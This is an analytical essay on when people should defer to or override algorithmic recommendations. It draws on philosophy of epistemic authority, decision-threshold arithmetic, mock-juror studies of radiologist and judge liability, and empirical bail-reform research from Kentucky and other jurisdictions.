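1. The authority's answer is evidence, and its weight depends on the authority's reliability.
2. I may have evidence that the authority did not consider.
3. A rational belief takes account of all the evidence I have.
4. I should therefore combine the answer with my own reasons.

Suppose that in 8 of the 41 disagreements the person has information the tool lacks, and is right in 7 of those 8. If the person overrides the tool in those 8 cases and defers in the other 33, accuracy rises from 80% to 86%.

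The views differ most over whether the authority has already considered the person's evidence. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons, and says that the expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence available to the layperson. Critics object that a patient then couldn't reject a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann replies that expert judgement replaces only reasons specific to the expert's field, so laypeople can still reject some absurd advice on other grounds.

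Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the standard objections to replacing one's own reasons with an authority's are stronger for AI than for human experts. Experts can overlook things that a non-expert knows, but an AI system's record of success may lead users to assume that it has considered everything. People can also become trapped in trusting a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, whereas many AI systems give no such warning. A doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis also has no reasons left with which to understand or check it.

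A defender of replacement could answer much of this by counting only systems with proven reliability as authorities. Lange's own proposal is also close to replacement in ordinary cases, because under it users should defer by default. They should not defer when the question is outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, or when an equally reliable authority disagrees. These three conditions concern whether the output deserves authority at all. The fourth condition, that the user has relevant evidence the system plausibly did not consider, conflicts most directly with replacement.

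In the bail example, a judge who lets the recommendation replace all other reasons ignores the employers' letters and detains people whose release would do less harm overall. But releasing just as many defendants on a hunch no better than chance does more harm than detaining everyone. The best practical argument for always deferring is therefore that people may be unable to tell good counter-evidence from bad, in which case deferring could work better than trying to weigh everything.

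### When does your own information justify an override?

Information supports an override only to the extent that it adds to what the tool has already used. If the tool takes employment into account, the letter may add little about the defendants whom the tool still recommends detaining. Suppose 30% of the harmless defendants in that group have a letter and 20% of the dangerous ones do. The letter's likelihood ratio is then 1.5, below the 1.7 needed for an override, even if letters separate harmless from dangerous defendants much better in general.

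Other facts undermine the recommendation itself. If the tool used the criminal record of someone else with the same name, its recommendation to detain is not evidence about this defendant. The judge should then go back to the risk for an average defendant, and if that is 15%, release is the better choice. Someone who favors replacement can agree, because the tool has not assessed the person in court.

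A person may also know more than the system about how bad each error would be. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring. The history of bleeding may give the doctor little reason to disagree, because the system adjusts its advice for bleeding risk. But the patient also tells the doctor about bad experiences with blood thinners and a fear of bleeding. Those experiences may change the estimate of the risk, and the fear may change how bad unnecessary treatment would be for this patient. Pozzi and colleagues argue that doctors should not adopt a general rule of deferring to the system, overruling it or asking another doctor.

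### What if the assumed cost is enormous?

If ignoring a correct alarm is a million times as bad as following a wrong one, it is rational to follow any alarm with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. An alarm that is right 1% of the time would then be effectively binding, because overriding it would require evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the alarm were wrong as if it were right. Anyone who can persuade an institution to assume a large enough harm from ignoring a correct alarm can therefore make a poor alarm binding without improving its accuracy.

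Jeffrey discusses the minimax rule, which has a similar effect. Under this rule, people choose the option with the least bad worst case. If wrongful release is four times as bad as wrongful detention, a judge using the rule to choose between detention and release would detain everyone, however low the risk. Jeffrey calls this "extreme conservatism or pessimism", though he concedes that maximum caution is sometimes wise and that he has no account of when.

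Someone who reasons from expected costs can reply that the cost and the probability must refer to the same event. Suppose one in every 1,000 harms by released defendants is a killing with a cost of 2,000, and the others cost 4 each. The average cost of a harm is about 6, so the threshold for detention is about 14%. Applying the cost of a killing to every missed court date would lower the threshold to 0.05%. The comparison must also include rare disasters caused by detention, such as a death in jail.

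Douglas says some chances of error, such as the chance of being struck by a meteorite, are too small to be worth considering. But a small chance can still matter if the loss is large enough. If the ratio is still a million after these corrections, the cost-based view implies that people should follow the alarm.

### Are some wrongs too serious to trade?

William Blackstone, an English jurist, wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that ratio means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

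This threshold does not determine how many errors of each kind a court will make. If 100 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty, a court using the threshold will convict them all. On average, it will convict five innocent people and acquit no guilty ones.

The criminal standard of proof is harder to explain by costs alone. Suppose that for some terrible crime a wrongful acquittal is five times as bad as a wrongful conviction, because the offender would strike again. To minimize expected cost, the court should convict anyone whose probability of guilt is above 1/6, including people who are probably innocent. Criminal courts don't lower the standard when the charge is more serious. Proof beyond reasonable doubt seems to protect each defendant from being used to reduce everyone else's risk.

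In a well-known thought experiment, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can identify the one who held back. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet many people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone.

Defenders of the cost-based view reply that these examples leave out some of the costs. If being in the yard is enough for a conviction, a prisoner who holds back gets the same punishment as one who attacks, so the threat of punishment deters nobody. A fixed standard of proof may also do less harm than letting officials lower it whenever they fear a terrible crime. These are good reasons for firm rules, but they make the protection of innocent people depend on its effects, so they will not satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to knowingly punish a person who is probably innocent.

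A court could instead minimise the expected harm from its errors within a limit that protects individuals. For example, it could refuse to detain anyone whose risk of harm is below 50%. A "detain" recommendation that is correct 30% of the time could then never justify detention by itself, however much harm a missed danger might cause.

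## Why does ignoring a correct recommendation often cost the decision-maker more?

A judge who releases a defendant against a "detain" recommendation may face a deviation penalty if the defendant then commits a crime. The penalty can come from written records, lawsuits and audits, from the fact that only some errors come to light, or from the judge's dislike of losses. Experiments to measure parts of this penalty with mock jurors and members of the public have produced conflicting results.

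### Records, lawsuits and audits

A warning can hurt the person who rejected it only if someone can later prove that it existed, which software makes easy. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store an AI system's findings with the patient's scans. It also cites a survey in which more than half of the breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

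*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Negligence normally means departing from customary care, and using AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. Court decisions offer little guidance so far. In September 2026, a medical ethicist reported that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

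Doctors already worry about both errors. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 42 physicians at one US health system. One wondered whether a tool's suicide-risk flag would make a doctor liable if the doctor talked to the patient and saw no immediate danger, but the patient later died. Another expected that a psychiatrist who just trusted the machine would also be at fault if a patient died.

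Audits can have a similar effect. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that official evaluations of judges assess their reasoning, not how their cases turned out. But the evaluators often know the outcome, which may affect how they view the reasoning. A release that was sensible at a 12.5% risk can look reckless if the defendant then commits a crime, especially if the file contains a "detain" recommendation. A manager can defend a disappointing hire more easily if every test result was favourable.

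### Errors that nobody sees

If a judge releases a dangerous defendant, the error produces a crime, a victim and perhaps a news story. Jailing a harmless defendant leaves no such evidence, because a jailed defendant commits no crime in the community whether or not they were dangerous. The defendant may be certain that they would have stayed out of trouble but cannot prove it.

Of the 100 defendants whom the tool recommends detaining, 30 would do harm if released. A judge who releases them all makes 30 errors that can come to light, each traceable to a particular defendant. Detaining them all produces 70 errors, but none can come to light in this way. Researchers might estimate the number of needless detentions by comparing the defendants of strict and lenient judges, but they could not say which 70 people were harmless. A critic could therefore attack the judge's overall record but rarely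 a particular decision.

Good overrides are also hard to see. Among the 48 defendants with letters from employers, 42 are harmless and 6 are dangerous. A judge who releases all 48 spares 42 people a needless detention and lets them go back to work. But the public mostly notices the 6 who do harm, and few people will credit the judge for the other 42.

This one-sided visibility lowers the judge's threshold for detention even without software. If only one needless detention in ten has consequences for the judge, a needless detention costs the judge 0.1 on average instead of 1, and the threshold falls from 20% to about 2%.

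Adding a recommendation makes the imbalance worse, because the penalty for deviating from it is also one-sided. A judge who releases someone against a "detain" recommendation can face a penalty if a crime exposes the error, but a judge who jails someone against a "release" recommendation probably won't, since nobody can show that it was an error. McLaughlin and Spiess see the same pattern in medicine and hiring. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, and a manager never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

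A "release" recommendation can still influence a judge by providing cover. If the defendant does harm, the judge can say that the tool also favoured release. Albright suggests that Kentucky judges responded to lenient recommendations for this reason. An experiment can separate cover from a penalty for going against the tool if it includes a group with no recommendation. Compared with a judge who made the same error without a recommendation, a judge who followed the tool would be blamed less if it provides cover, and a judge who went against it would be blamed more if there is a penalty.

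### Losses relative to the recommendation

A deviation penalty could exist even if nobody else learned of the override. McLaughlin and Spiess derive one from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. If the reference point is the outcome of following the recommendation, a bad override feels like a loss and a good one like a gain.

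Suppose the judge weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. After a "detain" recommendation, releasing a dangerous defendant feels like a loss of 2 × 4 = 8, while releasing a harmless one feels like a gain of 1. The judge therefore releases only defendants whose risk is at most 1/9, or about 11%, so the defendants with letters, whose risk is 12.5%, stay in jail. After a "release" recommendation, the threshold for detention rises from 20% to 33%.

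Unlike fear of publicity, loss aversion makes the judge reluctant to override a recommendation whether it is for release or detention. The penalty is 4 for a wrongful release and 1 for a wrongful detention, the less serious error. A familiar psychological theory would therefore produce a penalty, but this derivation is not evidence that judges treat recommendations as reference points.

### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

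Bernstein and colleagues tested the legal risk in an experiment with 1,334 US adults, published in 2025. Each participant read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about an AI system. The table uses figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* to show the percentage who sided against the radiologist.

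| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

For the brain bleed, there was clear evidence of a penalty for contradicting a correct AI, which raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points compared with having no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong lowered that share by about 6 points, but the difference could easily be chance, so the experiment provides little evidence that such agreement protects the radiologist. The pattern for cancer was similar, with a penalty of 13.5 points for contradicting a correct AI.

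A radiologist who missed the bleed was 1.46 times as likely to lose when the AI had found it as when the AI had also missed it. As a rough estimate for the bail example, if the judge's private cost of an error rises in the same proportion, a missed danger that costs 4 when the tool agreed with the judge costs about 5.8 when it disagreed. The threshold for detention then falls from 20% to about 15%. This distorts the judge's decisions, but it would not stop the judge from releasing the defendants with letters. The increase of about 1.8 is less than a third of the penalty of 6 in the earlier example.

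Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, 48.8% sided against the radiologist who had missed the bleed, a share not significantly different from that with no AI. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people often assume AI is always right and are more sympathetic once they know it isn't.

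However, error rates also helped the radiologist who had agreed with the AI. The gap between contradicting and agreeing with the AI was 14.8 points with error rates and 22.9 without them for the brain bleed, and 16.7 with them and 15.2 without them for cancer. The comparison is imperfect because participants heard about false alarms in one case and missed diagnoses in the other, but it suggests that a radiologist worried about lawsuits would have a reason to agree with the AI even if every jury heard its error rates.

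No participant in the experiment was asked to judge a radiologist who had followed a false alarm. The results therefore show that radiologists are judged more harshly for missing a danger when the AI had warned of it, but not how that compares with the judgment they would face for following wrong advice. A false alarm can also harm a patient, for example by delaying an urgent treatment.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the order of work affects how people judge the radiologist. They gave 282 people a similar story about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, and was left with permanent brain damage. Participants sided against the radiologist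 74.7% of the time when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

The radiologist rejected the same correct warning in both versions, but reading the scan twice removed most or all of the penalty. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the earlier result without AI. Jurors may simply think that a radiologist who reads the scan twice has taken more care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* also suggests that jurors may reward careful work, and that they may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The second explanation fits poorly, because the radiologist rejected the machine's finding.

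Baird, a co-author of both experiments, believes the penalty already influences radiologists. He says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if they disagree with AI and turn out to be wrong, "this will be used against you." Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. Neither experiment observed radiologists' decisions, so his account of how they respond remains a prediction.

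### Doctors who reject a treatment recommendation

Blame for a treatment decision may also depend on whether the doctor did what doctors normally do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) separated this from the effect of following AI advice. The study recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed its checks. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

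In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues later repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. A higher rating in the table means less blame.

| Participants | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | High dose, as AI advised | High dose, against AI advice |
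|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The cleanest measure of the deviation penalty compares doctors who gave the same dose with the same bad result. In the original experiment, going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Choosing the high dose instead of the standard one lowered it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended. So participants cared whether the doctor followed custom, but they cared more whether the doctor followed the AI.

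A doctor has to consider the effects of both rejecting the AI's advice and departing from custom. When the AI recommends the standard dose, rejecting its advice does both, and the rating falls by 1.90 points. When it recommends the high dose, accepting the advice means departing from custom, so the two effects work against each other. In the original experiment, accepting was still slightly safer for the doctor.

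When the study was repeated in the US, the penalty for going against the AI was 0.42 points, about a third of the original figure. Attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023, but the question's wording also differed slightly. German adults penalised the doctor even less, and hardly at all when the doctor gave the high dose. German physicians clearly penalised a colleague who gave the high dose against the AI's advice, but the difference for the standard dose was too small to be reliable in a sample of 248.

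These ratings all assume that the patient was harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely that harm is. A doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong may therefore reduce their legal risk by rejecting it, because the patient is less likely to be harmed and sue.

### Blame for judges

Experiments about judges had different results. Legal scholars had predicted that people would blame a judge less for an error if the judge had followed an algorithm's advice, and more if the judge had rejected it. Researchers tested this with 2,765 US adults from two representative samples. In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge has no advice. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise the judge, who either follows advice to grant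 probation or rejects advice to imprison the driver.

Participants blamed the judge slightly more whenever there was advice. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, blame was higher by 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm's wrong advice and by 6% when the judge rejected its correct advice. The two increases were not reliably different, and participants were no less likely to vote for either kind of judge in an election. The effects of advice were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations, whereas going against the AI lowered doctors' ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues.

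Participants did blame the algorithm when it gave wrong advice, but they did not blame the judge any less. Similarly, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found in three studies with 1,153 people that participants put much of the blame for harm by AI systems on the developers and users. Blame is not a fixed quantity, so blaming a machine doesn't necessarily reduce the blame that falls on people.

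A second experiment on judges, with 1,423 participants, found even smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. Following the advice may have failed to protect judges from blame because many participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgement. Among participants who read about a judge rejecting the algorithm's advice, those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. A judge whose voters distrust experts may therefore face no penalty for overriding the algorithm.

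Several differences could explain why contradicting a machine hurt radiologists but not judges. A brain bleed is already in the scan when the radiologist looks, so the AI can be right about a fact that the radiologist missed. At sentencing, a future drunk-driving crash can only be forecast, and a judge can reasonably disagree with a forecast that later comes true. People may also expect judges, more than doctors, to use their own judgement. Another difference is that participants gave a verdict on the radiologist but rated how much the judge was to blame. Timing is a less likely explanation, because Tobia and colleagues found a strong penalty for doctors in 2020, before the experiments on judges.

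The experiments on judges could not test both errors. The researchers could not write a comparable story about a needless detention, because nobody can know what the defendant would have done if released. The experiments also measured how the public reacts, whereas a judge acts on the reaction they expect. A judge who believes that one rejected warning could end their career will behave as if the penalty is large, even if most voters wouldn't care.

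### Umpires whose errors appear on a screen

In professional tennis, cameras record where every ball landed, so researchers can observe both kinds of error, which is unusual for real decisions. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system check it. The result appears on a large screen, so the crowd sees when the system overturns a call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' initial calls in 109 matches without these reviews and 589 matches with them.

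Officials became more likely to call close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share mistakenly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share mistakenly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues found no evidence that officials became less accurate overall, which might have happened if they had relied on the cameras to correct them.

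The rules may explain why officials preferred wrongly calling a ball "in" to wrongly calling it "out". After a wrong "in" call, the players carry on, and a successful challenge usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally. After overturning it, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. A wish to avoid being overruled explains the preference less well, because reviews corrected about 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, which would have been a reason to call more balls "out".

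Officials also called more close balls "in" later in a match after the system overturned an "out" call, and fewer after it overturned an "in" call. The reaction was stronger after a mistaken "out" call. Embarrassment could explain these changes, but so could learning, since each reversal also gives officials information about their own accuracy. The tournaments that introduced reviews were not chosen at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without reviews, the shift towards "in" was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

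Officials call each ball before seeing the machine's answer, so they cannot be following its advice. Yet the prospect of public correction appears to have changed which error they preferred to make, which makes the case useful for understanding why people defer.

### Explanations that do not rest on incentives

People may also follow software because they believe it too readily. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes automation bias as the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice, and separately mentions that people may follow a computer to reduce their own responsibility. A judge with automation bias overestimates how likely the recommendation is to be correct, while one who fears blame may estimate this accurately and still follow it.

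Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people often expect algorithms to be almost perfect and quickly lose trust in them after an error. The same person could therefore show automation bias with a new tool and algorithm aversion after seeing it fail.

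Advice often has modest effects in the laboratory, where no one's career is at stake. *Man and machine* (2026) reports one experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with an algorithm's help predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. If automation bias were strong enough to make a recommendation effectively binding, it would have produced larger changes.

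*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool for finding brain bleeds. Half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists this sceptical still order follow-up tests whenever the AI raises an alarm, excessive trust is unlikely to be the reason.

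To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to ask judges both how risky they think a defendant is and what they would decide. They would also need to vary whether anyone could trace an override to the judge. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a defendant with an employer's letter whom the tool recommends detaining. The defendant's true risk is 12.5%, and the social threshold is 20%.

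| Explanation | Risk the judge estimates | Decision if others can trace an override | Decision if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 12.5% | Release | Release |
| Fear of blame, with a penalty of 6 | 12.5% | Detain | Release |
| Loss aversion, with losses counting double | 12.5% | Detain | Detain |
| Automation bias | Too high, such as 30% | Detain | Detain |
| Algorithm aversion | Too low, such as 6% | Release | Release |

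Algorithm aversion leads to the right decision here, so an observer can detect it from decisions only in a different case, such as one where the judge knows nothing about the defendant except the "detain" recommendation. A judge who ignores the tool and assumes the average risk of 15% would wrongly release that defendant.

The judge's estimate may depend partly on the decision. A judge who detains a defendant out of fear may convince themselves that the defendant is dangerous, and this would look like automation bias. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for the estimate first and paying for accuracy.

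Another useful test is to attribute the same advice to a person. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are reactions to machines, so they should then weaken or disappear. But a written warning from a probation officer could expose a judge to as much criticism as one from software. In the larger experiment on judges, the amount of blame did not depend reliably on whether the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

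## What happens when judges receive recommendations on bail and sentencing?

A judge may see similar risk scores at a bail hearing and at sentencing, but the two decisions have different aims. A bail decision rests on a forecast about someone who has not been convicted. At sentencing, the judge punishes a convicted person and can consider the seriousness of the crime, the need to deter others, and the risk of reoffending. Jailing a harmless person before trial is plainly an error, but imprisoning someone who would never have reoffended may not be, if the crime deserved it. A correct recommendation is therefore easier to define for bail than for sentencing, and the strongest evidence comes from bail.

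### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Courts often introduce recommendations and predictions together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed a decision. Kentucky introduced them separately. A court officer already scored each defendant on 12 factors, such as pending charges and earlier failures to appear, and then phoned a judge, who set bail within minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the same scores but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. About 90% of defendants were in those groups, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To reject the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

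If recommendations affect judges' decisions only by providing information about risk, this one should have had very little effect. Albright tested this with more than 130,000 cases, using two research designs.

One design compares trends for low- and moderate-risk defendants with those for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation before or after the law. Anything else that made judges more lenient in June 2011 should have helped both groups. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones. Before the law, 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group had received it, so this was an increase of about 50%. Albright excluded offences for which the same law had police issue citations instead of making arrests, since that change would have altered the mix of defendants. The main weakness is that less than three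 months of usable data come from before the law, because Kentucky had revised its scoring in March. The two groups showed no sign of diverging in that time, but the period is short for checking this.

The other design compares defendants with nearly identical scores. A score of 13 counted as moderate and a score of 14 as high, so after the law only the defendant with 13 points received the recommendation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges released people just below each boundary than people just above it.

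| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high, where the recommendation stops | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low/moderate, where the recommendation is the same on both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The recommendation accounts for only part of the 12.7-percentage-point gap after the law. Judges also heard "high" instead of "moderate" for defendants with a score of 14, and those defendants were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges released only about 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40% relative to that rate.

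The 6.2-point estimate may still be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates how often judges had already been using it from the gap at the low/moderate boundary. That gap was 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases. The label "moderate" instead of "high" could have had an effect of at most 8.1 points, so hearing it in the remaining 20% of cases could explain up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30–40% for these marginal cases. The range allows for uncertainty about the label's effect but not for sampling error, which is considerable because the data include so few cases from before the law.

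Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that such a defendant is low-risk, yet the rate of release without money bail also rose in this group, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Even after the law, judges required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was to release the defendant without it. Judges did become more lenient, which probably reduced needless money bail but also increased the number of released people who missed court or committed a crime. Albright measured judges' decisions and not what defendants did afterwards, so we can't tell from the study how large either effect was.

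### Did the recommendation protect judges from blame?

Albright attributes the change to judges sharing the blame for a bad release with the legislature. Suppose a missed danger used to be four times as bad for the judge as a needless detention, and is now only twice as bad. The threshold for detention rises from 20% to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The judge then releases everyone with a risk between 20% and 33%, without having learned anything new about them.

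Some officials seem to think this way. Albright cites reports that after a bail reform in New York, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a deadly crime. Critics pointed out that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky data are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but weaker evidence that it worked by protecting them from blame, because Albright's model includes only one other explanation, that recommendations convey predictions. Judges may also have taken the law to show how the public weighs liberty against safety. A judge who came to see a needless detention as twice as bad as before would also have a threshold of 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, and would behave the same way.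 Having to give a reason could also discourage overrides, though a few words on the phone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

The result for the safest defendants is slightly hard for the liability account to explain, because protection from blame matters little when harm is unlikely. If the recommendation reduces the judge's blame by 2 units when a released defendant does harm, it reduces expected blame by 0.6 units for a defendant with a 30% risk but only 0.1 for one with a 5% risk. It could still change decisions about very safe defendants if judges feel almost none of the harm of a needless detention, which is plausible because such errors are so hard to see. Judges may also be wrong about the protection, since following the algorithm did not reduce the blame they received in the survey experiments on sentencing.

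Albright cites a similar example from immigration detention. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk assessment. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

As with a deviation penalty, the value of such cover depends on how judges were deciding before. It helps if they were too strict and does harm if they were not.

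### Most judges override badly, but a few do it well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges know when to override an algorithm, using bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020. Judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation, along with details that the algorithm did not use. In about 84% of cases, the algorithm recommended release with nothing stricter than regular check-ins. Release rates fell sharply at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so judges took some notice of it. But they also overrode it often, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

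A strict judge releases few people, so few released defendants will get into trouble by missing court or having a new arrest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 get into trouble. The algorithm would choose the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of them would have got into trouble, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

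A judge who does worse on this test makes more of both kinds of error. In the example, the judge released two more dangerous people than the algorithm would have. Since both release 70 people, the judge must also have jailed two more harmless people. The judge's decisions are therefore worse no matter how much more one kind of error matters than the other, as long as all errors of the same kind are equally bad.

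The selective labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimate what those people would have done as follows:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff.
2. Compare the judges who handled them. The court assigned cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people.
3. Measure how the rate of misconduct among released defendants changes from strict judges to lenient ones.
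4. Extend that trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone in the group. This gives the misconduct rate if the algorithm released them all.
5. Repeat with other cutoffs, to match each judge's actual release rate.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. *Man and machine* puts the number of judges at 62, so only about six did better than the algorithm, and the evidence that such a group exists is stronger than the evidence for what its members have in common.

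The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the bad judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The bad judges were also more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. An earlier simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, summarised in *Man and machine*, found that judges were also often too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too reluctant to release low-risk people whose charge was serious.

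The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain it, since such a crime may draw attention to lenient judges. The data can't show whether the judges overestimated the risk or estimated it correctly but feared the publicity.

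Judges in this city were free to reject the recommendations, and most would have made fewer errors of both kinds if they had deferred more. This supports the argument that always deferring can beat weighing everything when people cannot tell good counter-evidence from bad. The study shows that most judges would do better to release the same number of people but choose them in the algorithm's order. It doesn't show that judges should obey every recommendation, which would also mean adopting a threshold that someone else had chosen.

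### Two randomised trials of the same tool

In the PSA trials in Dane County and Utah, judges saw the tool's advice in a random selection of cases. The latest published analysis of the Dane County trial, by Ben-Michael and colleagues (September 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are still interim.

Random selection helps with the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose that in each group, 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. If judges release 60 of those 75 without cash bail when they don't have the tool and 62 when they do, needless cash bail falls from 15 to 13. The researchers don't know the figure of 75, so they can't calculate the total number of needless decisions, but they can calculate the change without identifying who received cash bail needlessly.

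In Dane County, seeing the tool's advice did not reliably change how often judges released someone who was then arrested again, or how often they imposed needless cash bail. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The 2025 results show no significant effect on accuracy for either group.

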